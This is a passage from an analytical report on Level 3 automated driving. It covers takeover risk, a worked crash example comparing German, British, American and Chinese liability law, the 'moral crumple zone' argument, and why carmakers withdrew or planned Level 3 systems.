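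| Chance that an automated stop ends in harm | Total with no driver, per million hours | Total with the driver | Prevented by the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.0 | 2.95 | 18.05 |
| 0.5% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.2% | 3.0 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 1.5 | 1.98 | −0.48 |

The driver's contribution is r(1 − m)(f − b), so it shrinks as the automated stop becomes nearly as safe as a takeover. Once they are equally safe, the driver's response makes no difference to safety, and if the stop becomes safer than a takeover, each takeover adds risk. If the maker keeps improving the stop, the car will eventually not need a fallback driver for safety, which is roughly what Level 4 means.

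SAE (2026) now places the boundary close to this point. A standards catalogue lists a September 2026 edition of J3016 with new short descriptions of the levels. In these descriptions, human driving at Level 4 is "not needed to mitigate risk". SAE cautions that they are not the formal definitions.

Level 3 and Level 4 can be hard to tell apart from the driver's seat, because either car might sound a chime, wait and then pull over. However, only the Level 3 design relies on the driver to respond. If someone in a Level 4 car does respond and wants to drive, the car could still check that they are fit to do so. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) assumes that it would, although J3016 does not explicitly require this.

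Level 4 is harder to reach where stopping is more dangerous. Bainbridge advised shutting a plant down automatically when this is simple and cheap. She thought the difficulty lay with systems that someone has to stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight. An automated car in a traffic jam is more like the plant, because it can stop in its lane with little danger, but at 130 km/h it is closer to the aircraft. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. She wrote that nobody should build the system if engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

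A low average is also not enough for Level 4, which requires the car to reach a minimal risk condition whenever necessary. A car might stop safely 999 times in 1,000 and still need a person the other time, when a fault has disabled both the main steering and its backup. As the automated stop improves, the fallback driver is therefore needed for safety only in the rarest and worst failures, which allow the least time to respond and which the driver has probably never practised.

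## Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

If a Level 3 car crashes during or just after a takeover, prosecutors may charge the driver, injured people will want compensation, and the authorities may restrict or withdraw the car's approval. These are criminal, civil and regulatory liability, respectively. They can fall on different people or companies after the same crash, depending on the country and on whether the human or the system was driving.

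### A crash 9.4 seconds after the request

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads a book. Roadworks have removed the lane markings, so the car issues a takeover request. A broken-down van is standing in the lane 240 m ahead, and the car does not slow down for it. The driver takes the wheel after eight seconds, when the van is 29 m away, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², about as hard as the car can. The car hits the van at about 55 km/h, 9.4 seconds after the request.

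Taking over in eight seconds is slow compared with most experiments, but it is within the ten seconds that UN rules normally allow. The car needs about 44 m to stop from 95 km/h, so to stop in time it had to start braking within 7.4 seconds of the request, while the automated driving system (ADS) was still driving. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, so the maker will have to explain why it did not. The driver will have to explain why they took eight seconds to take over, and perhaps why they did not steer around the van.

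The table gives the likely answers for Germany, and for Britain once its new law is fully in operation.

| | Before the request | 0 to 8 seconds | 8 to 9.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, Germany | The driver may read but must react to obvious trouble | The driver must take over without culpable delay | The driver answers for their own driving |
| Criminal, Britain | The driver is immune for the way the car drives | The driver is still immune | The driver answers for poor driving of their own, but not for what the car did earlier |
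| Civil, Germany | The keeper is liable without fault; the driver is liable unless they can show they were not at fault | The same | The same |
| Civil, Britain | The car's insurer pays | The car's insurer pays | The insurer pays, but may dispute which law applies |
| Regulatory, both | The company answers for how the car drives | It also answers for the notice the car gives | It answers for the situation the car handed over |

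### Was eight seconds too slow in Germany?

Germany added sections 1a and 1b to its Road Traffic Act on 21 June 2017. Until shortly before then, Level 3 driving was considered unlawful or at least legally problematic because it lets drivers turn their attention to other things, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The current text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026.

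Under section 1a, whoever switches the system on and uses it is still legally the driver, even while the car steers itself. Section 1b allows that driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided they stay receptive enough to take over at any time. When the system prompts them, they must resume driving *unverzüglich*, which in German law means without culpable delay. They must also resume driving when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

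The driver in the example was therefore entitled to read until the takeover request. Their duty to take over began with that request, and the act does not set a time limit in seconds. A prosecutor could argue that a driver who spent five seconds finishing a page was at fault for the delay, even though the car was due to keep driving for ten. A driver who spent those five seconds checking the mirrors would have a good defence.

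The act is no more exact about the car, which must give the driver "sufficient" time to take over. While the law was still a draft, the German consumer federation vzbv objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that it did not define when a takeover request counts as timely. If the crash went to trial, a judge would have to decide, with little help from the act, whether the driver was prompt and whether the car gave enough notice.

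### When does a British driver's immunity end?

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines responsibility more clearly, but drivers cannot rely on its rules yet. The government may not authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response to the draft statement by the trade body techUK, notes that Parliament still has to approve the final version. The sections on authorisation were not in force in June 2026.

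A few other parts of the Act already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that the existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* reports that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May. Neither change protects someone who looks away from the road, so if the crash happened in Britain today, the law would treat the person at the wheel as an ordinary driver.

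Once the government authorises cars, the fallback driver will be a *user-in-charge* while the system is driving and they are in a position to take control. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the car drives. They can still commit offences related to their own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the system work where it is not authorised.

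The immunity continues through the *transition period*, the Act's name for the time budget. A user-in-charge is protected until they take over, whether they do so early or late in that period. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* gives the end of a takeover request as a prime example of when the protection stops. If the user-in-charge has not taken over by then, they are responsible for any offence that follows, unless it results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed takeover.

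Assuming the period lasts ten seconds, the driver in the example takes over before it ends. They then stop being the user-in-charge and become responsible for their own driving. The Act still protects them if the offence results from something the car did earlier, as long as they have since driven as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This driver braked at once, but the car could no longer stop in time, so the defence looks strong if the next lane was full. If the lane was empty, a court would have to decide how quickly a competent driver who had just put down a book should have noticed that.

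A small change in the timing could weaken the defence. Read literally, the section that ends the immunity applies to any act after the transition period, even if the driver took over before the period ended. If the van had been 10 m further away, the car would have hit it at a lower speed, about 31 km/h, but 10.2 seconds after the request. The driver could then lose the immunity despite the milder crash, if the court treats the impact, rather than the earlier driving, as the relevant act.

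Under the Act, each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the driver's offence does not simply transfer to the company. The government may vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. For a company with thousands of cars on the road, a suspension would probably matter far more than a fine.

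### Who pays the injured people?

The people in the van can usually get compensation before anyone settles who was driving. In Germany the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for harm caused by its operation, even if not at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The insurer pays, and can then try to recover the money from the maker by showing that the car was defective.

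In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also makes the insurer responsible first for compensating people when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes the Act as already in force. In the example, a person was driving at the moment of impact, so the insurer might argue that ordinary negligence law applies. This would make little difference to the people in the van but could matter a great deal to an injured driver, who cannot claim compensation for their own negligence.

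Some makers have promised to accept liability. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo was not selling such a car at the time. Read literally, the promise would cover the first eight seconds of the example but perhaps not the crash, even though the car was still in autonomous mode when it could last have stopped in time. A maker's promise to pay also cannot protect the driver from a criminal conviction.

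### Florida, California and Shenzhen

American states have their own rules on who counts as the driver. Florida's traffic code treats the engaged system as the operator, whether or not anyone is in the car. The person in the example would become the operator only after eight seconds. California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat, so the same person would be the operator throughout. Neither definition settles a claim for compensation, because the people in the van could sue the driver for negligence and the maker for a defective product.

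A regulation that the city of Shenzhen adopted in 2022 sets out who pays after a crash, which China's planned technical rules do not. When an automated car with a driver is responsible for a crash, the driver pays first and can then claim from the maker or seller if a defect caused the crash. This gives injured people an obvious person to claim from, but the driver has to prove a defect in software that the maker understands far better.

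### Who can prove who was driving?

Germany requires Level 3 cars to keep a record for these disputes. Hoeren, in *§ 63a StVG und die Datenverarbeitung bei Kraftfahrzeugen*, explains that the car must store the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or a technical fault occurs. In the example, the entries for the request and the handover would show that the ADS was driving at the last moment it could have stopped the car, but not whether it had detected the van.

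The log's time stamps are also imprecise, so a recorded takeover time of eight seconds could be anywhere from six to ten. A driver who took over after six seconds had 82 m left and could have stopped, so a prosecutor would ask why they did not brake sooner. After ten seconds, the car would already have hit the van. Investigators would need the car's speed and braking data to narrow the range.

Access to the records is less settled. ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019), a position paper from Germany's largest motoring club, pointed out that the rules did not yet cover where the data should be stored or how people entitled to it could get it. According to DVR's *Stellungnahme zur Ausgestaltung des Fahrmodusspeichers* (2021), a statement by the German Road Safety Council, the car's keeper must hand over the data. The council wants the data copied to a neutral store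 outside the car as soon as possible. Lobbyregister's *Datenspeicherung über automatisierten Fahrbetrieb gesetzlich regeln* (2024) still listed this demand in June 2026.

Holding the log in a neutral store would help when the car's keeper, driver and maker have different interests. For example, the log might clear a driver who had borrowed the car but embarrass the maker. The log would also still be available if the owner sold or scrapped the car before anyone requested the data.

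Who holds the record matters more in Britain, because a driver who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. A driver who argues instead that the car handled a missed takeover badly need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The government may require companies to share data with public authorities and private businesses, such as insurers, but the Act does not list drivers among the recipients. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), updated on 24 September, still describes access to vehicle data as one of the most significant issues for insurers. Drivers facing prosecution need the data at least as much and have less legal support.

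### Does the driver become a "moral crumple zone"?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But a valve had jammed, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which gave them the wrong answer.

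Her account of aviation is closer to Level 3. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane crashes because the pilot and the automation worked badly together, the certified equipment has not failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. The maker of a Level 3 car could similarly argue that the car was due to give the full ten seconds' notice and that a person was steering when it crashed.

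Elish does not claim this happens after every failure. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and the public learned of the overdoses only after months of investigation. She also says her article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The Tempe prosecution only partly fits her account, because the test driver was also breaking a rule she knew.

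Britain's criminal law does the most to prevent this. Its Act protects the driver before and during the transition period and, in some cases, from the consequences of what the car did before handing over control, but the burden of proof weakens that protection. German law allows drivers to look away but requires them to react to "obvious circumstances", and signs of trouble can look much more obvious after a crash than before it. California's definition of the operator comes closest to what Elish describes, although being the operator does not by itself make someone negligent.

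Even a good law may not help drivers who don't use it, and Elish warns that people may not assert their legal rights if they believe they are at fault. Someone who was holding the wheel when the car hit the van will probably feel responsible, and may plead guilty before anyone has examined the log.

People outside the car can also be blamed. Google's self-driving test cars were involved in a surprising number of rear-end crashes, which the company attributed to human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have contributed by driving more cautiously than the people behind expected. A driver who hits a car that has automatically stopped in a live lane could be blamed in a similar way, because police would find a stationary car with its hazard lamps on and the driver who ran into it.

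### Should the driver keep any duties?

The FIA said in 2026 that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. This fits the purpose of Level 3. A maker that tells people they may stop watching the road cannot fairly blame them for missing something on it, and only the maker can fix the software in every other car.

However, some duties make sense only for the person in the seat, who can see ice covering the camera before switching the system on and can feel a tyre burst. The British Act keeps duties like these. It treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other legal purposes, and makes it an offence to use an automated car if its state would have been obviously dangerous to a competent and careful user when the system was engaged. If that state causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A driver with no duties might also treat a takeover request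 as optional.

The harder disagreement is over the time budget, the period when the car has issued a takeover request but is still driving. German law requires drivers to act without delay, which gives them a reason to hurry, whereas Britain will let them use the whole period without losing their immunity. Quick takeovers were often poor in the takeover experiments, which supports the British approach. Its weakness is that it gives a driver who spends nine seconds reading the same protection as one who spends them checking the mirrors.

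### Can a designer or an assessor be held to account?

The example crash might have resulted from a training set with too few stationary vans, or from a braking threshold that several people agreed on years earlier. When so many people contribute to a system, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands", and Elish notes that she illustrated it with the Therac-25, a machine to which many programmers and managers had contributed.

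German criminal law makes it difficult to assign responsibility for a faulty design, because it applies to people and not to companies. A prosecutor who suspected negligence would have to show that a particular engineer or manager made a mistake that caused the crash. The Road Traffic Act requires the manufacturer to make a binding declaration that a Level 3 car meets the legal requirements, but this declaration comes from the company and need not name the person who chose the braking threshold.

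The British Act reaches individuals through the information they give the government. A company that supplies false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, will commit an offence. Three groups of people may be personally liable:

- The government may require the company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information. That person also commits the offence unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. They cannot rely on the company's own precautions.
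- Senior managers commit it if they consented to the offence or connived in it.
- Anyone who destroys or alters safety information to keep it from the government commits an offence, whatever their position.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and someone then dies or suffers serious injury in an incident of that kind.

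Investigators will also be able to require a company to produce current or former staff for interview, including people outside the United Kingdom. Prosecutors generally cannot use what someone says in an interview in a criminal case against them, except for offences such as lying to the investigation, so an engineer can admit to a poor design decision with less fear of prosecution.

None of these offences covers an honest engineering mistake. A safety manager who approved too short a time budget, recorded the reasons and gave the government accurate information would not commit any of them, even if people died as a result. This makes it easier for engineers to record their doubts. It also means that the people who spent months on the braking system could not be prosecuted under these sections for getting it wrong, even though the driver in the example could be prosecuted for a decision made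 in under two seconds.

Assessors are harder still to hold to account. An outside assessor paid by the maker could have to attend an interview, since that power covers anyone who has done any paid work for the company. But the information offences do not cover an assessor who accepts a weak safety case in good faith. Carmakers pointed out the same gap in the January 2026 draft of the UN rules.

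## Should carmakers sell Level 3 cars?

At the start of 2026, Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the only carmakers offering Level 3 cars in Germany. Both have since left Level 3 out of their revised flagship saloons, mainly because too few customers wanted it. Ford and General Motors still plan to let drivers look away from the road starting in 2028, and several carmakers in China hope to do so sooner. Industry executives disagree about whether a car should rely on a driver who has stopped watching the road, and whether carmakers can make money from Level 3.

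### What is on sale and what is planned

Mercedes introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It has since paused the system, which was still the only Level 3 system in the country at the time, InsideEVs reports. The revised S-Class has a Level 2 system instead, according to WardsAuto. Mercedes is developing a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a driverless S-Class prototype in Abu Dhabi.

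BMW began offering Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series in March 2024 and dropped it with the 2026 facelift. The option cost €6,000 according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, although BMWBLOG gives a German list price of €5,110. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, announced in February 2025 that its own Level 3 system was ready. Six months later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) reported that the company had never launched it.

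China's industry ministry gave its first two Level 3 approvals in December 2025, to a Changan saloon and BAIC's Arcfox AlphaS. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes them as approvals for sale, but Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes the Arcfox cars as a pilot fleet on designated routes. The approvals alone therefore don't show that private buyers can use the feature. A ministry official said in 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026) that a second batch of approvals was still in progress in October.

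Other companies in China have permission only to test. Volkswagen has a permit for road tests in Hefei, but the permit doesn't allow it to sell Level 3 cars to customers (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). The company hasn't disclosed how many cars it is testing or which roads they may use. It hopes to deliver its first Level 3 features in the second half of 2027 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). BYD is testing at up to 120 km/h, and one of its executives expects Level 3 systems to come into use in 2028 (Türkiye Gazetesi, *BYD'den otonom sürüşte yeni seviye! 120 km/sa hızda L3 seviye testi*). BAIC and Huawei are testing a people carrier at the same speed, including in the dark and in light to moderate rain or snow (*Первый китайский автопроизводитель начал испытания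 автопилота уровня L3*, 2026).

Advertising can make these cars sound closer to approval than they are. The Chinese brand AITO fits what it calls a Level 3 architecture to every new M8 and M9, but owners cannot use Level 3 on the road until the authorities approve it, according to unwire.hk's *賽力斯問界發布 L3 自動駕駛架構 「脫手脫眼」核心體驗須絕對安全* (2026). From 1 July 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard will require such systems to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Changan expects to mass-produce Level 3 cars that year, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026).

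In the United States, Ford plans to offer Level 3 for an extra fee on a new family of electric cars, TimesLIVE reports. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that General Motors will start with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Honda has also announced plans for an eyes-off system.

| Maker | Roads and top speed | Position in late 2026 | Source |
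|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Germany, 95 km/h; California and Nevada, 40 mph (64 km/h) | Paused; faster successor planned | heise online, WardsAuto |
| BMW | Germany, 60 km/h; not in rain, roadworks or wintry weather below 3°C | Withdrawn from the 7 Series | BMWBLOG |
| Stellantis | Never launched | Shelved | Reuters |
| Changan | Designated expressways in Chongqing, 50 km/h | Conditional approval | UA.News |
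| BAIC Arcfox | Three routes in Beijing, 80 km/h | Conditional approval; pilot fleet | UA.News, Xinhua |
| Volkswagen | Hefei; speed not disclosed | Test permit only | Lambert |
| BYD | Public roads in China, 120 km/h | Test permit only | Türkiye Gazetesi |
| Ford | Certain highways | Planned for 2028 | TimesLIVE |
| General Motors | Mapped North American highways | Planned for 2028; rejects the Level 3 label | Walford |

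### The record on the road

The Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October 2026, but Xinhua doesn't report how many crashes or takeover requests it had. Even without a crash, that distance would be too short to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. At the overall American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 0.2 crashes in 150,000 km. If the fleet had none, that would show with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is less than about 17 times theirs.

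Companies publish much larger totals for other kinds of driving. AITO claims more than 12 billion km of assisted driving, but its drivers were supposed to be supervising, so the figure provides no evidence about people who have looked away. General Motors' pre-production vehicles have covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months. The company can use those miles to find software faults, but not to learn how customers respond to a takeover request after a year of ownership.

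General Motors has also put hundreds of volunteers in real cars inside a simulator that surrounds them with a virtual road, and recorded their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress, according to the Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026). This may help the company choose better warnings, although the volunteers know they are in a test.

Li Bin, founder of the Chinese carmaker NIO, wants insurers and other third parties to supply real accident rates so that customers can see whether a system is safer than a human driver. Insurers handle claims involving many makers' cars and don't depend on good publicity for any one maker. But for Level 3, they would also need to know whether the system was driving just before the crash. Otherwise, a crash two seconds after the driver took over would look like ordinary human error.

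### Why the early sellers stopped

BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for the company to make a profit, and that it would return to higher levels of automation when it had a workable business model. Mercedes halted its American programme because low speeds, restricted conditions and geographic limits held back demand, according to a Reuters report on TimesLIVE. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that certifying the system state by state was complex.

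Stellantis likewise blamed limited demand and said its technology was ready. Three people familiar with the programme told Reuters that the reasons also included high costs and technological challenges. Those challenges may have been safety problems, but the report doesn't specify.

None of these companies said it withdrew because the cars were dangerous, but a company has good reason to give a commercial explanation rather than admit its product was unsafe. A lack of buyers doesn't show whether the cars were safe. The consultancy TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) suggests that demand was only part of BMW's reason and argues that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". BMW's strict limits on the system are consistent with that view, because they kept it out of many situations in which a handover would have been hardest.

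Those limits also made the option poor value. Suppose a BMW owner pays €5,110 for it, keeps the car for four years and drives to work 220 days a year. If the system can drive for half an hour each day, each hour of free time costs about €12. If traffic is slow enough for only five minutes a day, each hour costs about €70.

A higher speed limit would make the system useful on far more journeys, but it would also make a late takeover or an automated stop in a live lane more dangerous. The safety and commercial questions are therefore hard to separate, because few people have a reason to buy the kind of Level 3 car that is easiest to make safe.

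### What supporters hope to gain

Doug Field, who leads Ford's electric-vehicle and software work, argues that Level 3 can save drivers time immediately and affordably. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, thinks customers will pay more if they can do something else instead of watching the road. He expects a group of companies to launch systems around 2028 that work at motorway speeds and on more roads than today's. If he is right, carmakers will be able to see whether people dislike Level 3 itself or only disliked its early limits.

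A carmaker can start with a small operational design domain (ODD), such as motorways, where traffic is more predictable than in cities and there are no cyclists or pedestrians in normal use, and expand it later. Supporters can also present Level 3 as a manageable first step for this reason, but a Level 4 car can start with a small ODD too. The particular advantage of Level 3 is that the maker can start selling before the car can handle every failure and every exit from its ODD, because a person will deal with some of them.

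The third argument is that Level 3 could make responsibility for crashes clearer. A Level 2 driver may have their hands off the wheel for an hour and still be to blame for a crash. S&P Global describes the manufacturer as liable at Level 3 and above, which would make the driver's position clearer, but the law varies by country and during a takeover. An American law-journal article cited by Reuters calls liability murky and warns that the technology may never reach the market without a regulatory solution that the public accepts. For now, this argument mainly supports writing good liability law, because not every Level 3 buyer has clear responsibility yet.

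### Objections to the handover and the cost

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, says a Level 3 car must be able to keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer, while it waits for the driver to take over. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 217 m in six seconds. A system that can reliably drive that far after reaching its limits already does much of what Level 4 requires. Smith thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful.

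John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, says carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 are finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Paul Thomas, who heads Bosch's North American business, doubts that Level 3 will ever make financial sense. Like Field, who has a product to sell, neither man is neutral, since Krafcik led a company built on driverless cars and Bosch supplies carmakers.

Their financial case is easier to check. In a McKinsey survey reported by Reuters, industry participants put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. A carmaker that charged $6,000 for the option and kept all of it would have to sell it on 250,000 cars to recover $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of the extra sensors and backup hardware in each car.

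The cost of developing Level 3 is hard to recover from luxury cars alone. The Escalade IQ starts at more than $125,000 and sells in small numbers, and General Motors intends to bring its system to pickups and petrol SUVs later. Ford wants to put Level 3 on cheaper cars from the start. Both plans would spread the development cost over more buyers and put many more fallback drivers on the road.

### Why Google took the driver out

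Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, made this choice for safety reasons before it had a product to sell. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) explains the decision. In autumn 2012 the project lent modified Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove onto the motorway, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

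The drivers liked the cars. Google's Chris Urmson told a conference covered by Fortune (2016) that one woman had the energy to exercise and cook after work, and that a Porsche owner who had called the project "stupid" didn't want to give the automated car back. But the drivers soon stopped paying attention. While his car was travelling at 65 mph, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

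Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but research on takeovers worried the company. In one study for the US road-safety regulator, some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. Google decided to build cars that needed no human intervention, partly because it also wanted to help people who cannot drive.

Like the Uber test driver in Tempe, the volunteers were supposed to keep watching the road, so the trial is only indirect evidence about Level 3. It suggests that people quickly come to trust a car and become deeply absorbed in something else. Waymo doesn't report how many volunteers looked away or how often, so other companies cannot use the trial to estimate risk.

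### Better Level 2, or straight to Level 4?

Most makers that have retreated from Level 3 now sell more capable Level 2 systems. BMW charges €1,450 for one on the iX3, less than a third of the price of its old Level 3 option. In November 2026 Mercedes won German approval for a system that can drive from start to destination under the driver's supervision (CNA, *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*, 2026). In the United States, Mercedes plans to offer hands-free motorway driving from spring 2027 at up to 85 mph, more than twice Drive Pilot's top speed there (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, 2026).

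Advanced Level 2 systems are commercially attractive because carmakers can sell them in more places than Level 3 systems, with less backup hardware, and the driver stays responsible. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026.

The safety argument for this shift is weaker, because it makes the driver watch the road again, which Google's volunteers did badly. A modern system may do better, because makers now use cameras to check where the driver is looking, and Waymo mentions no alerts based on the driver's gaze in the Google trial.

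People in a Level 4 car don't have to watch the road or take over, and companies already run such cars as taxis. Goldman Sachs counted roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025 and forecasts about a million by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). A fleet operator can spread the cost of expensive sensors over many paid trips a day, keep its cars in areas it knows well and have staff help them remotely. A private owner uses the car much less and expects it to work in unfamiliar places too, such as on holiday. Ordinary buyers who choose Level 4 over Level 3 may therefore have to wait years, and most of them will drive by hand or supervise a Level 2 system in the meantime.

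General Motors claims it can avoid the choice by skipping Level 3. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026, as Walford reports from The Drive. He sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that don't, and says the company will go directly to the second kind. GM's Escalade test cars have backup steering, braking and power, which Mercedes would also have to add to its current system to reach Level 3.

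Earlier reports said the General Motors system would still need a person at motorway exits. If safety depends on that person responding, they are a fallback driver, whatever General Motors calls the system.
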